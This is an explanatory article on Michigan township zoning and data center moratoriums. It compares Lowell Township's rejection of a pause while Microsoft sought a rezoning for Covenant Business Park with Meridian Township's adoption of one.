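# Michigan townships split on data center moratoriums: Lowell, Meridian and Microsoft's proposed campus

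## What is a data center moratorium, and who decides in a Michigan township?

On May 18, 2026, the board of Lowell Charter Township, near Grand Rapids, voted 5-2 against a six-month moratorium on data centers while Microsoft was seeking zoning for a campus there. A day later, the board of Meridian Township, near Lansing, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, though it had no data center proposal before it, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026). Neither board approved or banned a data center.

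A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving applications for a particular land use, usually while local officials write rules for it. Michigan communities have used moratoriums for wind and solar projects, billboards, scrapyards and marijuana businesses, according to Michigan State University Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*.

A data center is a building or room that houses servers and the networking, power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Some are no bigger than a closet. The recent disputes concern hyperscale data centers, very large sites that usually serve one cloud or AI company and draw tens to hundreds of megawatts or more. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) defines them as housing more than 5,000 servers, in anything from 10,000 to millions of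 square feet. A campus in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, would need 1,400 megawatts, equal to about 4% of the total capacity of Michigan's power plants in 2024, which was just over 32,000 megawatts.

### The township board and the planning commission

Every part of Michigan outside a city belongs to a township, the smallest general unit of local government. Lowell and Meridian are charter townships, which the Michigan Legislature's *Charter Township Act* (1947) introduced as an alternative to the older general law township. The act gives all lawmaking power in a charter township to a board of seven elected members: a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees.

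The board's main power over a data center is zoning, which divides land into districts and lists the uses each district allows. The Michigan Legislature gave it that power in the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006). A township with its own zoning ordinance does not have to follow the county's. The state controls some related matters, such as large water withdrawals, but the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, has no authority over where a data center goes.

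The planning commission is a separate, appointed body. It holds public hearings on zoning changes, and the zoning ordinance often gives it the final decision on site plans. It can only make recommendations on zoning changes, which go to the board whether the commission favors or opposes them, according to the Michigan Townships Association's *Charter Ordinance Checklists* (2022). A moratorium can follow the same process. In Silver Creek Township's *Resolution 2026 003 Data Centers* (2026), the planning commission recommended a 12-month moratorium on May 27, 2026, but only the township board could adopt it.

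### The approvals a large project may need

A project may need several approvals, depending on what the zoning already allows on its site.

A **text amendment** changes the wording of the zoning ordinance, for example by adding data centers to the uses a district allows. The township board or the township planning commission can start one. The township commission publishes notice at least 15 days before holding a hearing, then votes on a recommendation. The county planning commission then has 30 days to comment, unless the county has waived its right of review. The township board can then reject the amendment, approve it with or without changes, or send it back to the township commission. Approval takes a majority of the board's full membership, so a seven-member board needs four votes even if some members are absent.

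**Rezoning** moves land from one zoning district to another, such as from agricultural to industrial, which changes what the owner may build there. The process is much the same, except that it usually begins with a landowner's application. If the request covers ten or fewer adjacent properties, the township must also mail notice to owners and occupants within 300 feet. A rezoning that conflicts with the township's master plan, the long-range plan on which its zoning is based, may also require a change to that plan.

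In a **conditional rezoning**, the landowner offers binding limits on the use or development of the land in return for new zoning. The offer must be voluntary and in writing. The Michigan Legislature barred townships from requiring such an offer as a condition of rezoning, and from adding to the conditions during the period set for meeting them. If the owner doesn't meet the conditions in that period, the land returns to its previous zoning.

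Some zoning ordinances allow certain uses in a district only with a **special land use permit**, which requires a case-by-case review. The ordinance specifies who decides, which may be the planning commission, the board or a zoning official. It also sets the standards for the decision, which must cover matters such as compatibility with neighboring land and the capacity of public services. Whoever decides may attach reasonable conditions and must explain the decision in writing.

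**Site plan.** This is the detailed layout of the buildings, roads and other works on the property. Review tests it against written requirements.

A township has much more discretion over some of these approvals than others. A board deciding on a text amendment or a rezoning is making law, and it has broad discretion to refuse, within limits that courts enforce. For a special land use, the township judges whether the project meets the standards, but Michigan law requires approval if it does. The township has the least discretion over a site plan, which it must approve if the plan contains the required information and complies with the rules, even if the project is unpopular.

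The same holds for a permitted use, one the zoning already allows in a district. Planners call this building "by right". The University of Michigan guide says Michigan communities very commonly treat industry this way in industrial zones, and suggests that they consider special land use review for larger buildings, such as those over 15,000 square feet. How a board words a text amendment can therefore matter more than anything it does later. If the amendment makes data centers a permitted use in an industrial district, a company with land there needs little more than a compliant site plan, whereas making them a special land use lets the township keep a second review, with conditions.

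Township lawyers tend to prefer the second course. In *Data Center Zoning Considerations*, a presentation to the Michigan Townships Association's conference, Anema (2026) recommended special land use review with objective, measurable standards for things like noise, cooling and lighting. He also warned against standards no developer could meet, which a court might treat as a ban.

### The voters' power to petition

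Township voters can force a public vote on a zoning change that their board has adopted. The timetable is short:

1. Within seven days after the township publishes notice of the change, a registered voter files a notice of intent with the township clerk. This puts the change on hold.
2. Within 30 days after publication, the petitioners file signatures from registered voters equal to at least 15% of the votes cast in the township for all candidates at the last election for governor. If 10,000 people voted in that race, they need 1,500 signatures.
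3. If the clerk finds the petition adequate, the change stays on hold until the next regular election or a special election. It takes effect only if a majority approves it.

If nobody files enough valid signatures in time, the board's decision stands.

The procedure covers text amendments and rezonings, including conditional rezonings, but not special land use permits. Anema listed this exemption among the permits' advantages for townships. It is a drawback for residents who oppose a project, because their chance to petition comes when the board changes the zoning and may have passed by the time a company applies for its permit. The procedure also applies only to measures a board has adopted, so residents cannot use it to get a moratorium that their board has voted down.

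### How a board adopts a moratorium

No Michigan statute expressly authorizes a local moratorium or sets a procedure for one. Townships rely on court decisions that have accepted short pauses, and on their general powers to zone and to protect public health and safety. Michigan State University Extension's *Caution* suggests that townships write into their zoning ordinances an explicit power to impose moratoriums of up to six months, perhaps with one extension of the same length. Hopkins Township's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment Temporary Moratorium Authority and Temporary Moratorium For Data Centers* (2026) created such a power and immediately used it to impose a moratorium until April 15, 2027, or until new rules take effect.

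A charter township normally needs two meetings to pass an ordinance. At the first, often called the first reading, a member introduces the full text. The township then publishes the text, and the board votes on final adoption at a later meeting. The board can skip this wait only for an emergency ordinance. After adoption, the township publishes the ordinance again, in full or in summary. Allendale Charter Township (2026), west of Grand Rapids, gave its moratorium ordinance a first reading on May 26 and left the adoption date blank for a later meeting. Meridian's board voted first on May 7, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township board takes next steps to adopt data center moratorium* (2026), and again on May 19.

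Some boards have used a resolution instead, which is quicker because it needs no first reading, but risky. In *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al* (2018), a wind company challenged a 12-month moratorium that a township board had passed by resolution two days after four new members took office. The township argued that it had only paused permits and left its zoning alone. Judge Thomas Ludington of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan disagreed, because the township had to consider wind applications before the moratorium and did not consider them during it. The pause had therefore changed the zoning and was valid only if the board had followed the Zoning Enabling Act. On that reasoning, even an ordinance could be vulnerable if the board skipped the planning commission's hearing. But Michigan appellate courts have upheld some moratoriums passed by resolution,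 so the question is not settled.

### A moratorium ordinance in Marengo Township

Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) is a typical example. Marengo, a rural township in Calhoun County in southern Michigan, is a general law township, so it could introduce and adopt the ordinance at a single meeting. It did so by a 5-0 vote on February 24, 2026. The ordinance took effect on March 6, when the township published a summary.

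The board defined a data center as a facility "used primarily for the storage, management, processing, and transmission of digital data", including the computer equipment inside it. The definition also covers supporting infrastructure such as generators, water cooling and substations. It has no minimum size, so it would apply to a small server building as well as a hyperscale campus.

The board's first reason for the pause was that Marengo's zoning ordinance did not define data centers or set rules for them. The board also cited concerns about water, energy and noise, and the risk that a developer would build in an unsuitable place before the township had rules. It found that studying the local effects and assessing the regulations would take several months. Such findings matter if a landowner sues, since a township may have to show that its pause addresses a real problem and will last no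 longer than the work requires.

Marengo's ordinance halts the permitting, consideration, approval, construction and installation of all data centers for one year, or until the township puts regulations in place. The board can extend it by resolution, with no limit on the length or number of extensions. These terms are looser than Michigan State University Extension advises. Its educators expect courts to be skeptical of any moratorium longer than a year. During an extension, but not in the first year, a landowner who can prove "immediate and irreparable harm" at a public hearing may ask the board for a waiver.

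Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratirum Ordinance* [sic], by contrast, is an article of the zoning ordinance itself. It bars the township from accepting or processing applications for six months or until new zoning rules take effect, whichever comes first. It too allows extensions by resolution, but it doesn't define a data center, so people could disagree about what it covers.

Six months is a short time for the work involved. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises municipalities, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026) that even six months to a year could be a "pretty tight timeline". Townships typically review their master plan, commission studies of water, power and noise, then draft a text amendment. The amendment must then go through the hearing, county review, two board meetings and publication described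 above, which can alone take nearly three months.

### Neither a ban nor an approval

When a moratorium expires, the township is supposed to have rules under which a company can apply. State law generally forbids a township from permanently excluding a lawful land use where there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association, speaking to Michigan Public, called the idea that townships can simply ban data centers a common misconception. A moratorium on new applications also does not undo approvals the township has already given. *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports that the pause Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, adopted in March 2026 did not affect Project Flex, a planned 1.8-million-square-foot campus that already had approval.

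Some headlines about the May votes blurred these distinctions. Michigan Public's headline said one township had "just rejected data centers" while the other "stays open to them". The first was Meridian, whose board had no data center proposal before it and adopted a pause to write rules in case one came. Lowell's board turned down a pause, but its vote did not rezone any land or approve a site plan, and Microsoft still needed the zoning it was seeking. After the vote, the Lowell board set up a committee to draft a data center ordinance. Meridian had adopted its moratorium to do the same work, but Lowell could keep accepting and reviewing applications in the meantime.

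## What does Microsoft want to build in Lowell Township?

Microsoft wants to build five data center buildings, an electrical substation and an office building at Covenant Business Park, an undeveloped site beside Interstate 96. Construction would take about ten years. The company presented this plan to the township's planning commission on June 8, 2026, three weeks after the board's vote, according to FOX 17's local television report *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting*. By then residents had been arguing about a data center for six months, at first without knowing which company wanted it.

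### The site

Covenant Business Park lies at the southwest corner of Cascade Road and Alden Nash Avenue, just north of the highway. It covers 237 acres, about 190 of them developable, according to *State awards $17.5 million grant to prepare Lowell Township's Covenant Business Park* (2024) from The Right Place, an economic development organization for the Grand Rapids area. Data Center Map's directory entry, *Microsoft Lowell Township*, lists 235 acres. Franklin Partners, an Illinois developer, owns the park.

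The township had wanted development there for decades. Its supervisor, Jerry Hale, said in 2024 that the property had been in the master plan for more than 30 years, but that a lack of infrastructure had stalled development. The state grant was to cover half the cost of preparing the site, mainly by extending sewers. The Right Place's *Covenant Business Park of Lowell Charter Township* cited interest from manufacturers and technology firms and suggested that the site could support 3,000 jobs paying an average of $24 an hour.

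Residents United for a Healthy Lowell (2026), which opposes the data center, says in its petition *Big Tech Wants Our Community* that the original talk was of a hotel and shops, with the wetlands left in place.

The two sides also describe the existing zoning differently. The site is a planned unit development (PUD), a type of zoning in which a developer follows an overall plan approved by the township. The Right Place says this PUD is for industrial and commercial uses, while Residents United describe it as mixed-use zoning that includes housing and recreation. Another opposing petition, *No Lowell Data Center*, calls it an "I-PUD", presumably short for industrial PUD, which fits The Right Place's description better. Under either description, a data center there needed a zoning change.

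### What the City of Lowell controls

The City of Lowell is separate from the township but has a large stake in the site. In the fall of 2024, the two governments approved an agreement under Michigan's Public Act 425, which lets municipalities transfer land between them by contract for a limited time. According to The Right Place's *Lowell, Lowell Charter Township Approve Cooperation Agreement for Development* (2024), the land becomes part of the city for 50 years, and the two governments can renew the arrangement for another 50. After that, the land returns to the township.

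The city provides police, fire and emergency services, assesses the property and collects the taxes. The township is responsible for code enforcement, special assessments, and the water and wastewater lines. The township's master plan and zoning still apply, so Microsoft needs the township board's approval even though the agreement places the land in the city.

The city would levy 15.7 mills on property in the park and pass 6 of them to the township. A mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of taxable value. An owner would pay $15,700 a year on each $1 million of taxable value, with $9,700 going to the city and $6,000 to the township.

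The agreement was to take effect only after both governments approved new water and wastewater agreements. The city has no vote on the rezoning, but it runs the treatment plants, so the project would be difficult to carry out without its cooperation.

### From an unnamed company to Microsoft

By early December 2025, the township was considering a request to rezone the park for a data center. The request would move the land from planned unit development (PUD) zoning to the light industrial district and make data centers a permitted use in that district. Data Center Map lists Franklin Lowell LLC as the original applicant, and Franklin Partners represented the project in public.

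Officials would say only that the company behind the request was American-owned. The City of Lowell called the deal a "private transaction", according to FOX 17's *Lowell Planning Commission to consider rezoning for future data center* (2025). Residents United say that a five-year non-disclosure agreement from January 2025 also kept the buyer's name secret.

Residents had less than two weeks between the first open house and the scheduled final decision on the rezoning. Staff from Franklin Partners and the electric utility, Consumers Energy, were available to answer questions at the first open houses on December 2 and 3. The planning commission was due to take up the rezoning on December 8 and the township board to vote on December 15, according to WGVU's *Public input sought as Lowell leaders considers rezoning for data center* (2025).

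The December 8 hearing never began because too many people came. The township hall has a capacity of 121, and the crowd spilled into the hallway. David Simmonds, the commission's chair, said the hearing would be postponed unless a significant number of people left. Nobody seemed to object, FOX 17 reported, and Simmonds moved to adjourn. The commission later rescheduled the hearing for January 12 at Lowell High School.

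On December 12 the City of Lowell announced that it was "suspending its participation" in the project. It said it would be open to returning if the company provided details of its water and wastewater needs. Franklin Partners' preliminary estimate at the time was about 30,000 gallons of water a day. Before the announcement, city manager Mike Burns had said he saw no sign of a problem with supply, according to FOX 17's *City of Lowell 'suspending its participation' in development of potential data center*. The city did not immediately explain what had changed.

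Six days later the township put the rezoning on hold and canceled the January hearing. Franklin Partners had asked for "an indefinite suspension of the application", which it could end by written notice, according to WGVU's *Lowell Township data center application paused indefinitely pending more information*. The pause was voluntary and did not stop anyone else from applying, so it was not a moratorium.

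Hale said the township had been thinking of stepping back anyway. "We have not been able to get them to commit to anything," he said in FOX 17's *'We don't have answers'*. He wanted a traffic study, the name of the company, and details of the project's water use and environmental impact. He also gave a reason to keep considering the project. The city needed to double its water plant's capacity with or without a data center, at an estimated cost of $10 million. A development agreement could pass that cost to the data center, but Hale said local ratepayers would pay if the township turned the project down.

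Microsoft identified itself as the company behind the proposed data center in a letter to the township dated January 2, 2026, which became public on January 7. Microsoft (2026) wrote that it was looking at land in the township, including Covenant Business Park, and had asked the seller to pause the rezoning so that it could spend time with the community first. It said its planning was at "the most preliminary stage" and that it did not yet know what the project would look like or when construction would start. The township thanked the company for coming forward and invited it to board meetings, according to FOX 17's *Microsoft behind proposed Lowell Township data center project, company confirms*.

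By then, Residents United was also objecting to the secrecy itself, calling it a "fundamental breach of public trust" and asking the township to stop signing non-disclosure agreements. The group says Microsoft released the township and the city from their agreements in February, but that some earlier information remains withheld.

Microsoft held its own open house on March 5 at an event center in the township. Its display boards mostly covered its general practices and its pledges to communities across the United States. They also included concept drawings of the Lowell campus, each with a note that the design was not final. The company said its newest data centers use water mainly for drinking, handwashing and restrooms, with some more used during construction and testing. It told visitors it would review their feedback before continuing with the rezoning.

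### The revised application

According to WOOD Radio's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request*, the application that reached the planning commission in June consisted of a conditional rezoning of several parcels and a text amendment that would add data centers to the permitted uses in the township's light industrial district.

Microsoft needed both changes because the land was outside the light industrial district and the district did not allow data centers. The 2025 request had the same basic structure, but Microsoft emphasized that the new version came with a set of binding commitments.

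The physical plan was also more specific than what the public had seen in December. Besides the five data center buildings, substation and office building, it included smaller supporting structures. Microsoft's representatives said the layout would protect environmental features and limit light pollution. A separate section examines the likely water use and noise.

The text amendment would apply to all light industrial land in the township, while the conditions in Microsoft's conditional rezoning would apply only to the land being rezoned. If the board adopted Microsoft's wording, another company that owned light industrial land could propose a data center as a permitted use without making any of Microsoft's promises. It would still have to meet the ordinance's general standards and get site plan approval.

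As a permitted use, Microsoft's own campus would also avoid the second review required for a special land use. The board could change the proposed amendment to require that review, or write its own amendment. *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee the board set up after the May vote presented a draft data center ordinance of nearly 30 pages. Microsoft may therefore apply under much more detailed rules than those it proposed.

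### The conditions Microsoft offered

In a statement to FOX 17 about its revised requests in Lowell and in Gaines Charter Township, another Kent County community where it plans a data center, Microsoft listed three "binding commitments":

- **Property tax:** to "forgo property tax abatements", so that the revenue supports schools, roads and emergency services.
- **Electricity and infrastructure:** to "pay our fair share for electricity and infrastructure upgrades".
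- **Water:** to "utilize water-efficient designs".

This is the company's summary for the press. How far the commitments legally bind the company would depend on the terms in the application and on what the board accepted.

The tax commitment is the easiest to check, because a company either seeks a property tax abatement or does not. It does not cover the separate sales and use tax exemptions for data centers that Michigan lawmakers approved in 2024.

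The other two are looser. "Fair share" could mean the full cost of any new power lines and substations, or only the part a utility's normal rates assign to a large customer. "Water-efficient" does not set a limit in gallons. The city and township had described a firmer limit in December 2025, when they said a development agreement would hold the data center to one-sixth of the expanded water plant's planned capacity of 3 million gallons a day. That would be 500,000 gallons a day, far above the 30,000 Franklin Partners had estimated.

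At the March open house, Microsoft promised to replenish more water than it used, train local construction workers and invest in local nonprofits. None of these promises was among the three commitments in its June statement. A general company pledge is not part of the zoning, unlike a condition of the rezoning.

Because the offer has to be voluntary, the township could not add the missing promises itself. But it can write limits on noise, lighting or cooling into its ordinance, where they would apply to every data center.

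### The $1 billion estimate

Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Microsoft was considering a "$1 billion hyperscale data center campus", but gave no source for the amount. The figure seems to come from local officials, who had used it since December 2025 as the top of a range. That month, FOX 17 reported that the City of Lowell expected a total investment of $500 million to $1 billion. WGVU gave the same range and estimated that the project would create up to 2,000 temporary construction jobs and 250 to 400 permanent ones. In January, a report on the financial site Finviz attributed the range to the township and said the investment would come over three to five years.

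Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed any of these amounts. It gave no cost in its January letter, on its open house boards, or in its statements to Michigan Public and FOX 17.

The local estimate of $500 million to $1 billion may also be out of date, and Microsoft has not published its own. Officials were using the estimate before Microsoft had identified itself or presented the five-building plan, and its period of three to five years does not match the ten years of construction that the company described in June. FOX 17 put the cost of the Saline Township campus at $16 billion, or about $11 million for each of its 1,400 megawatts. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for a campus of roughly 90 megawatts, toward the low end for a hyperscale site. The comparison is rough because some cost totals include the servers and others cover only land and buildings.

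### Who owns the land

Microsoft did not own the site when the board voted in May or when the planning commission took up the application in June. Franklin Partners still owned it in January, according to WGVU's *Microsoft identifies itself as company behind proposed Lowell Township data center*, and WOOD Radio reported in June that Microsoft had no property in the park. In July, Microsoft's *Lowell Charter Township public meeting recap* still described the company as "considering the purchase of land". Neither company appears to have announced a sale by early December 2026.

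Elsewhere in West Michigan, Microsoft bought more than 300 acres in Gaines Township in November 2024, before submitting formal plans, and it also owns land in Dorr Township. In Lowell, it has sought the zoning before buying the land, so a refusal would not leave it with land it could not use as planned. Franklin Partners still owns the land and so remains part of the application.

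## Why did Lowell Township vote against a pause?

The five board members who voted against the moratorium gave few public reasons. Trustee Andy Vander Ziel said the township needed expert advice as it considered its next steps, including whether to adopt a moratorium. Trustee Carlton Blough proposed a working group to draft rules for data centers. News reports of the meeting include no explanation from the other three.

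Franklin Partners suspended its rezoning application voluntarily, so residents who wanted a pause that the developer could not end by itself needed the township board to adopt one.

### The campaign for a moratorium

Residents United for a Healthy Lowell began pushing for a moratorium in January 2026, according to its co-founder, Betsy Lopez Wagner. That month hundreds of people filled Lowell High School's performing arts center for a township board meeting, even though the data center was not on the agenda. Speakers worried about water rates, energy costs and the environment, and many complained about a lack of transparency. One resident asked her neighbors to give the project a chance, warning that if nothing else came to the site "we aren't going to have any money". FOX 17's *Proposed Lowell Microsoft data center sparks heated debate at township board meeting* reported that the audience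 booed.

Residents United asked for more than the board later considered. In its petition, *Big Tech Wants Our Community*, which has about 2,550 signatures, the group called for a 12-month moratorium. It also asked for independent studies of water use, air quality, noise and light, and for disclosure of how much water and infrastructure the project would need.

The group also asked the township to deny the rezoning "now and in the future". A temporary moratorium could not achieve that.

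### The first reading in April

The board gave the moratorium ordinance its first reading on April 20. The pause would have lasted six months, half as long as Residents United had requested.

Lopez Wagner supported a moratorium as a way to write better rules. "A moratorium allows planning boards and councils to research and design appropriate zoning," she said in WGVU's *Lowell Township weighs six-month moratorium on Microsoft data center development*. She went further at the meeting and told the board that the data center "has no home here in Lowell", according to FOX 17's *Neighbors push for moratorium on data centers in Lowell Township*.

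The board did not vote that night, as is normal at a first reading. Supervisor Jerry Hale said the second reading would be on the agenda for the next meeting, on May 18.

Hoodline's *Lowell Data Center Showdown* (2026) called the proposed pause a freeze on new data center permits, while WOOD Radio called it a moratorium on "data center discussions". The difference matters because Microsoft was still seeking zoning changes, and the board could still have considered those under a freeze on permits alone.

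### The vote on May 18

About 120 people came to the performing arts center for the second reading. Most speakers supported the moratorium, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center*. One of them, Jessica Mazarka, offered to help the board form a committee of experts to set limits on a Microsoft data center.

Clerk Monica Burtt, a board member, argued for the pause. She said it would give the board and the planning commission "time to establish a zoning ordinance to consider all the comments and the concerns" of the previous six months. She did not say in those remarks whether she opposed the data center.

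The moratorium failed 5-2:

| Member | Office | Vote | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monica Burtt | Clerk | Yes | A pause would give time to write an ordinance |
| Ronda Benedict | Treasurer | Yes | None reported |
| Andy Vander Ziel | Trustee | No | The township should consult experts and be deliberate |
| Carlton Blough | Trustee | No | None reported, but he proposed the working group |
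| Jerry Hale | Supervisor | No | None reported |
| Mark Anderson | Trustee | No | None reported |
| William Thompson | Trustee | No | None reported |

WGVU identified Burtt as a yes vote, and Michigan Public identified Vander Ziel as a no. Benedict's yes vote is less well documented. Hoodline, a site that produces articles with AI assistance, reported it and cited the news outlet MLive. If Burtt and Benedict cast the only two yes votes, the other five members of the seven-person board must have voted no.

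Benedict was also the board's representative on the planning commission, according to the December 2025 contact list in *No Lowell Data Center*. The commission would have to hold the hearing on any new data center rules.

The audience booed the result, and some people called for the recall of the members who had voted no.

### The reasons for voting no

Vander Ziel, who gave the fullest explanation on record, argued in effect that the board should learn more before deciding whether it needed a pause. "I am not a subject matter expert," he said, according to Michigan Public. He wanted the board to bring in people who were, or to "phone a friend", and he supported setting up a committee. He also said the township should be deliberate about any future steps, including a moratorium.

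Supporters of the moratorium thought the pause should come first, because it would give the board time to learn. Jessica S (2026), in *Recall the Lowell Township Trustees Who Voted Against the Data Center Moratorium*, wrote that Vander Ziel had asked the board to be "methodical" and then "voted to skip the one tool designed to do exactly that". She also wrote that Blough had admitted he did not fully understand the issues. Both claims come from an opponent's account of the meeting, which does not quote Blough directly.

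Her criticism of Vander Ziel's reasoning has some merit. A township can consult experts during a moratorium, and in his reported remarks he explained why he wanted a committee but not why the board should keep accepting applications while the committee worked. The board could still adopt a moratorium later if the committee recommended one. But it would normally have to start again with another first reading, so it could not respond quickly if an application moved faster than expected.

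Hale had spoken in favor of developing the site long before the vote. In 2024 he said the land had "a much higher and better use than for farmland", according to FOX 17's *200+ acres in Kent Co. receives millions from state for development*. In December 2025 he also argued that a data center could help pay for a larger water plant. He did not offer either argument as a reason for voting against the moratorium.

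A board might also reject a pause because it fears being sued or losing tax revenue, but news reports do not attribute either reason to any of the five.

### The state grant for water and sewer lines

At the same meeting, the board approved a sub-grant agreement under Michigan's Strategic Site Readiness Program, which helps pay to prepare land for business development. The money was for water and sewer upgrades at Covenant Business Park. Most speakers had opposed the agreement.

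The grant agreement passed 4-3, according to Hoodline, which cited MLive. WGVU also reported that it passed but gave no count, and neither outlet listed individual votes. The moratorium had only two supporters, so if the count is right, at least one member who voted against the moratorium also voted against the grant agreement.

The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *$87.5 Million in Grants Strengthen and Accelerate Site Readiness Efforts* (2024) lists The Right Place as the recipient of the $17.5 million state award behind the agreement. The agreement was probably called a "sub-grant" because The Right Place was passing state money on to the township. Reports of the May vote do not specify whether the agreement covered the full amount.

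The full cost of preparing Covenant Business Park was $35 million, twice the state award, according to WGVU's *Lowell Charter Township receives state funding for Covenant Business Park preparation* (2024). The landowner had spent years trying to get the city and township to agree on extending city sewers to the highway, according to *Industrial park near I-96 one step closer to reality* in Lowell's First Look.

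The board approved the agreement on the same night that it declined to pause applications. Opponents had a practical reason to resist the agreement, because the new water and sewer lines would make the site more suitable for a data center. But approving it was not a vote for Microsoft, since the state made the award nearly two years before the data center proposal became public, and the lines could serve a factory or warehouse just as well.

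The grant also makes it less clear who will pay for infrastructure upgrades. Microsoft later promised in a statement to cover its "fair share," but it did not mention the sewer work that the state was already helping to fund.

### The working group

The board also voted to create a working group to draft a data center zoning ordinance and advise the board. It would have two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens.

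This gave residents a direct part in writing the rules, as Mazarka had offered, but officials would hold four of the seven seats and citizens three. Vander Ziel had argued that a committee was needed because the board lacked expertise, yet the membership that WGVU reported did not reserve a seat for an engineer, a planner or any other specialist. The group could still consult outside specialists.

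The group's draft would still have to go through the usual steps for a text amendment, and Microsoft could continue with its application in the meantime.

### Could the township write good rules without a pause?

The township did manage to draft detailed rules without a moratorium. The group presented its draft ordinance on November 16, 2026, according to Meyer.

A six-month moratorium that took effect on May 18 would have expired on November 18, two days after the group presented its draft. Adopting the draft could take nearly three more months, so the board would have had to extend the moratorium until the rules were ready. The 12 months that Residents United wanted would probably have been enough.

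The comparison is imperfect because officials might have finished sooner if they had not also been handling Microsoft's application. Three weeks after the vote, the planning commission met for nearly six and a half hours about the project, including about three hours of public comment, and reached no decision. It then scheduled two workshops and another regular meeting on the project for June and July, according to FOX 17. Two of its members also sat on the working group. A moratorium that covered rezoning requests would have let the commission concentrate on the ordinance.

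The application gave officials a specific project to study. Microsoft presented its plan, and the commission invited Consumers Energy to one of the workshops. During a moratorium, officials writing rules would have had to request such information without an active application.

Other townships' experience suggests that a pause does not guarantee quick results. Howell Township, between Lansing and Detroit, adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20, 2025, while developers were seeking a conditional rezoning for a $1 billion data center. In July 2026, the township's Resident Research Committee was still asking the board to help move the ordinance review forward (*Status of the Data Center Ordinance Review*, 2026). Solon Township was on its fifth draft in June 2026, when its own moratorium was close to ending.

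Howell's pause may have had a different effect. The developers withdrew their rezoning request within weeks, saying they had listened to the community, according to Planet Detroit's *Billion dollar data center paused* (2025). It is hard to tell how much the pause contributed, because it followed months of public opposition. Opponents also objected to a waiver clause that they thought defeated the moratorium's purpose, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted*.

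### What the township risked either way

The main danger of going without a moratorium was that the board would have to act on Microsoft's request before it had its own rules. If the board had first made data centers a permitted use in the light industrial district, stricter rules might have come too late for some projects there.

The board could largely control this risk because Microsoft needed its approval for the zoning changes. But without a moratorium, residents had to rely on the board to withhold approval until the ordinance was ready, and many did not trust it to do so.

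The existing zoning may also have had a gap that a moratorium could have closed. *No Lowell Data Center* claims that in early 2025 the planning commission added data centers to the uses acceptable in a planned unit development, without discussing the change in public. If the change took effect, a developer might have been able to seek approval under the park's existing zoning. Franklin Partners and Microsoft both sought a rezoning instead, which suggests that they thought the existing zoning was insufficient.

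A moratorium also carried risks, including a lawsuit. In *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (Milligan, 2026), Joe McManus, the supervisor of Garfield Township in northern Michigan, said some communities had adopted "knee-jerk moratoriums" and were losing in court. Lowell's proposal was less hasty, with four weeks between its two readings. Refusing a project outright could also lead to a lawsuit. After Saline Township refused one, the developer sued and the township settled, according to Michigan Public (2026).

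The other risk was that Microsoft would leave, and with it property tax revenue that local officials said could reach millions of dollars. The company's response in Dorr Township makes this seem less likely. Dorr adopted a 12-month moratorium, according to Town Broadcast's *Dorr Twp. approves 12-month moratorium on data centers*, and Microsoft said it was "in full support of this measure". But Microsoft already owned land in Dorr and had not bought the Lowell site, so it could have left Lowell at less cost.

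Voting no also had political consequences. By mid-June, a county commission had approved recall petitions against Hale, Anderson and Thompson accusing them of ignoring residents' concerns, according to FOX 17's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* (2026).

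## Why did Meridian Township adopt a pause with no project proposed?

Meridian's board wanted zoning rules for data centers in place before any developer applied, and the township's ordinance had none. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson thought a proposal was unlikely but said the township would have to handle one carefully if it came. The board paused battery storage projects at the same meeting, for much the same reason.

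### What the board adopted

Meridian Township's records show two moratoriums, Ordinance 2026-03 for data centers and Ordinance 2026-04 for battery energy storage systems. WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* described them as a single six-month moratorium. The two ran on the same timetable, but the board could extend or replace each one separately.

The board discussed both pauses as a single agenda item on April 7 (Meridian Township, 2026). WKAR reported that some members initially doubted whether a moratorium was the best approach. On May 7, the board voted 7-0 to introduce each ordinance, according to draft minutes (Meridian Township, 2026). It adopted both on May 19.

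The township's legal notices, *Zoning Amendment #2026-03 (Data Center Moratorium)* (2026) and *Zoning Amendment #2026-04 (Battery Energy Storage Systems Moratorium)* (2026), are both dated June 3. The ordinances were to take effect immediately after publication, so the six-month moratoriums would end around December 3, 2026. They would end on November 19 if counted from the board's vote.

Nobody from the public spoke about either pause at the May 7 meeting. The four people who commented at the start talked about a bike route, aerial photography, backyard chickens and an expired rental license. About 120 people came to Lowell's vote eleven days later.

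The data center ordinance in Meridian Township's (2026) May 7 board packet is much like Marengo Township's. It has the same definition of a data center, the same waiver clause and the same open-ended power to extend the pause. The main difference is that Meridian's pause lasts six months, while Marengo's lasts a year.

The township's notice called the data center ordinance a zoning amendment, but the board does not seem to have treated it as one. Planning director Tim Schmitt's memo described votes at two board meetings and did not mention a planning commission hearing on the pause. A rezoning adopted on May 7 was to take effect seven days after publication, which leaves time for voters to start a petition, but the moratorium had no such delay. A landowner could raise these points in court, since the judge in the Ellington Township case treated a moratorium as a change in zoning. The risk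 was small in Meridian because no developer had a pending application.

### Why the board also paused battery storage

A battery energy storage system is a large set of rechargeable batteries that stores electricity from the grid or a nearby power plant and releases it later. Grid operators use them to match supply to demand, for example by storing solar power at midday for use in the evening.

Meridian's energy storage ordinance covers facilities whose main purpose is to send stored power back to the public grid. It would not cover home batteries or batteries that only back up a data center. The data center ordinance covers those backup batteries because it lists battery storage among a data center's typical equipment.

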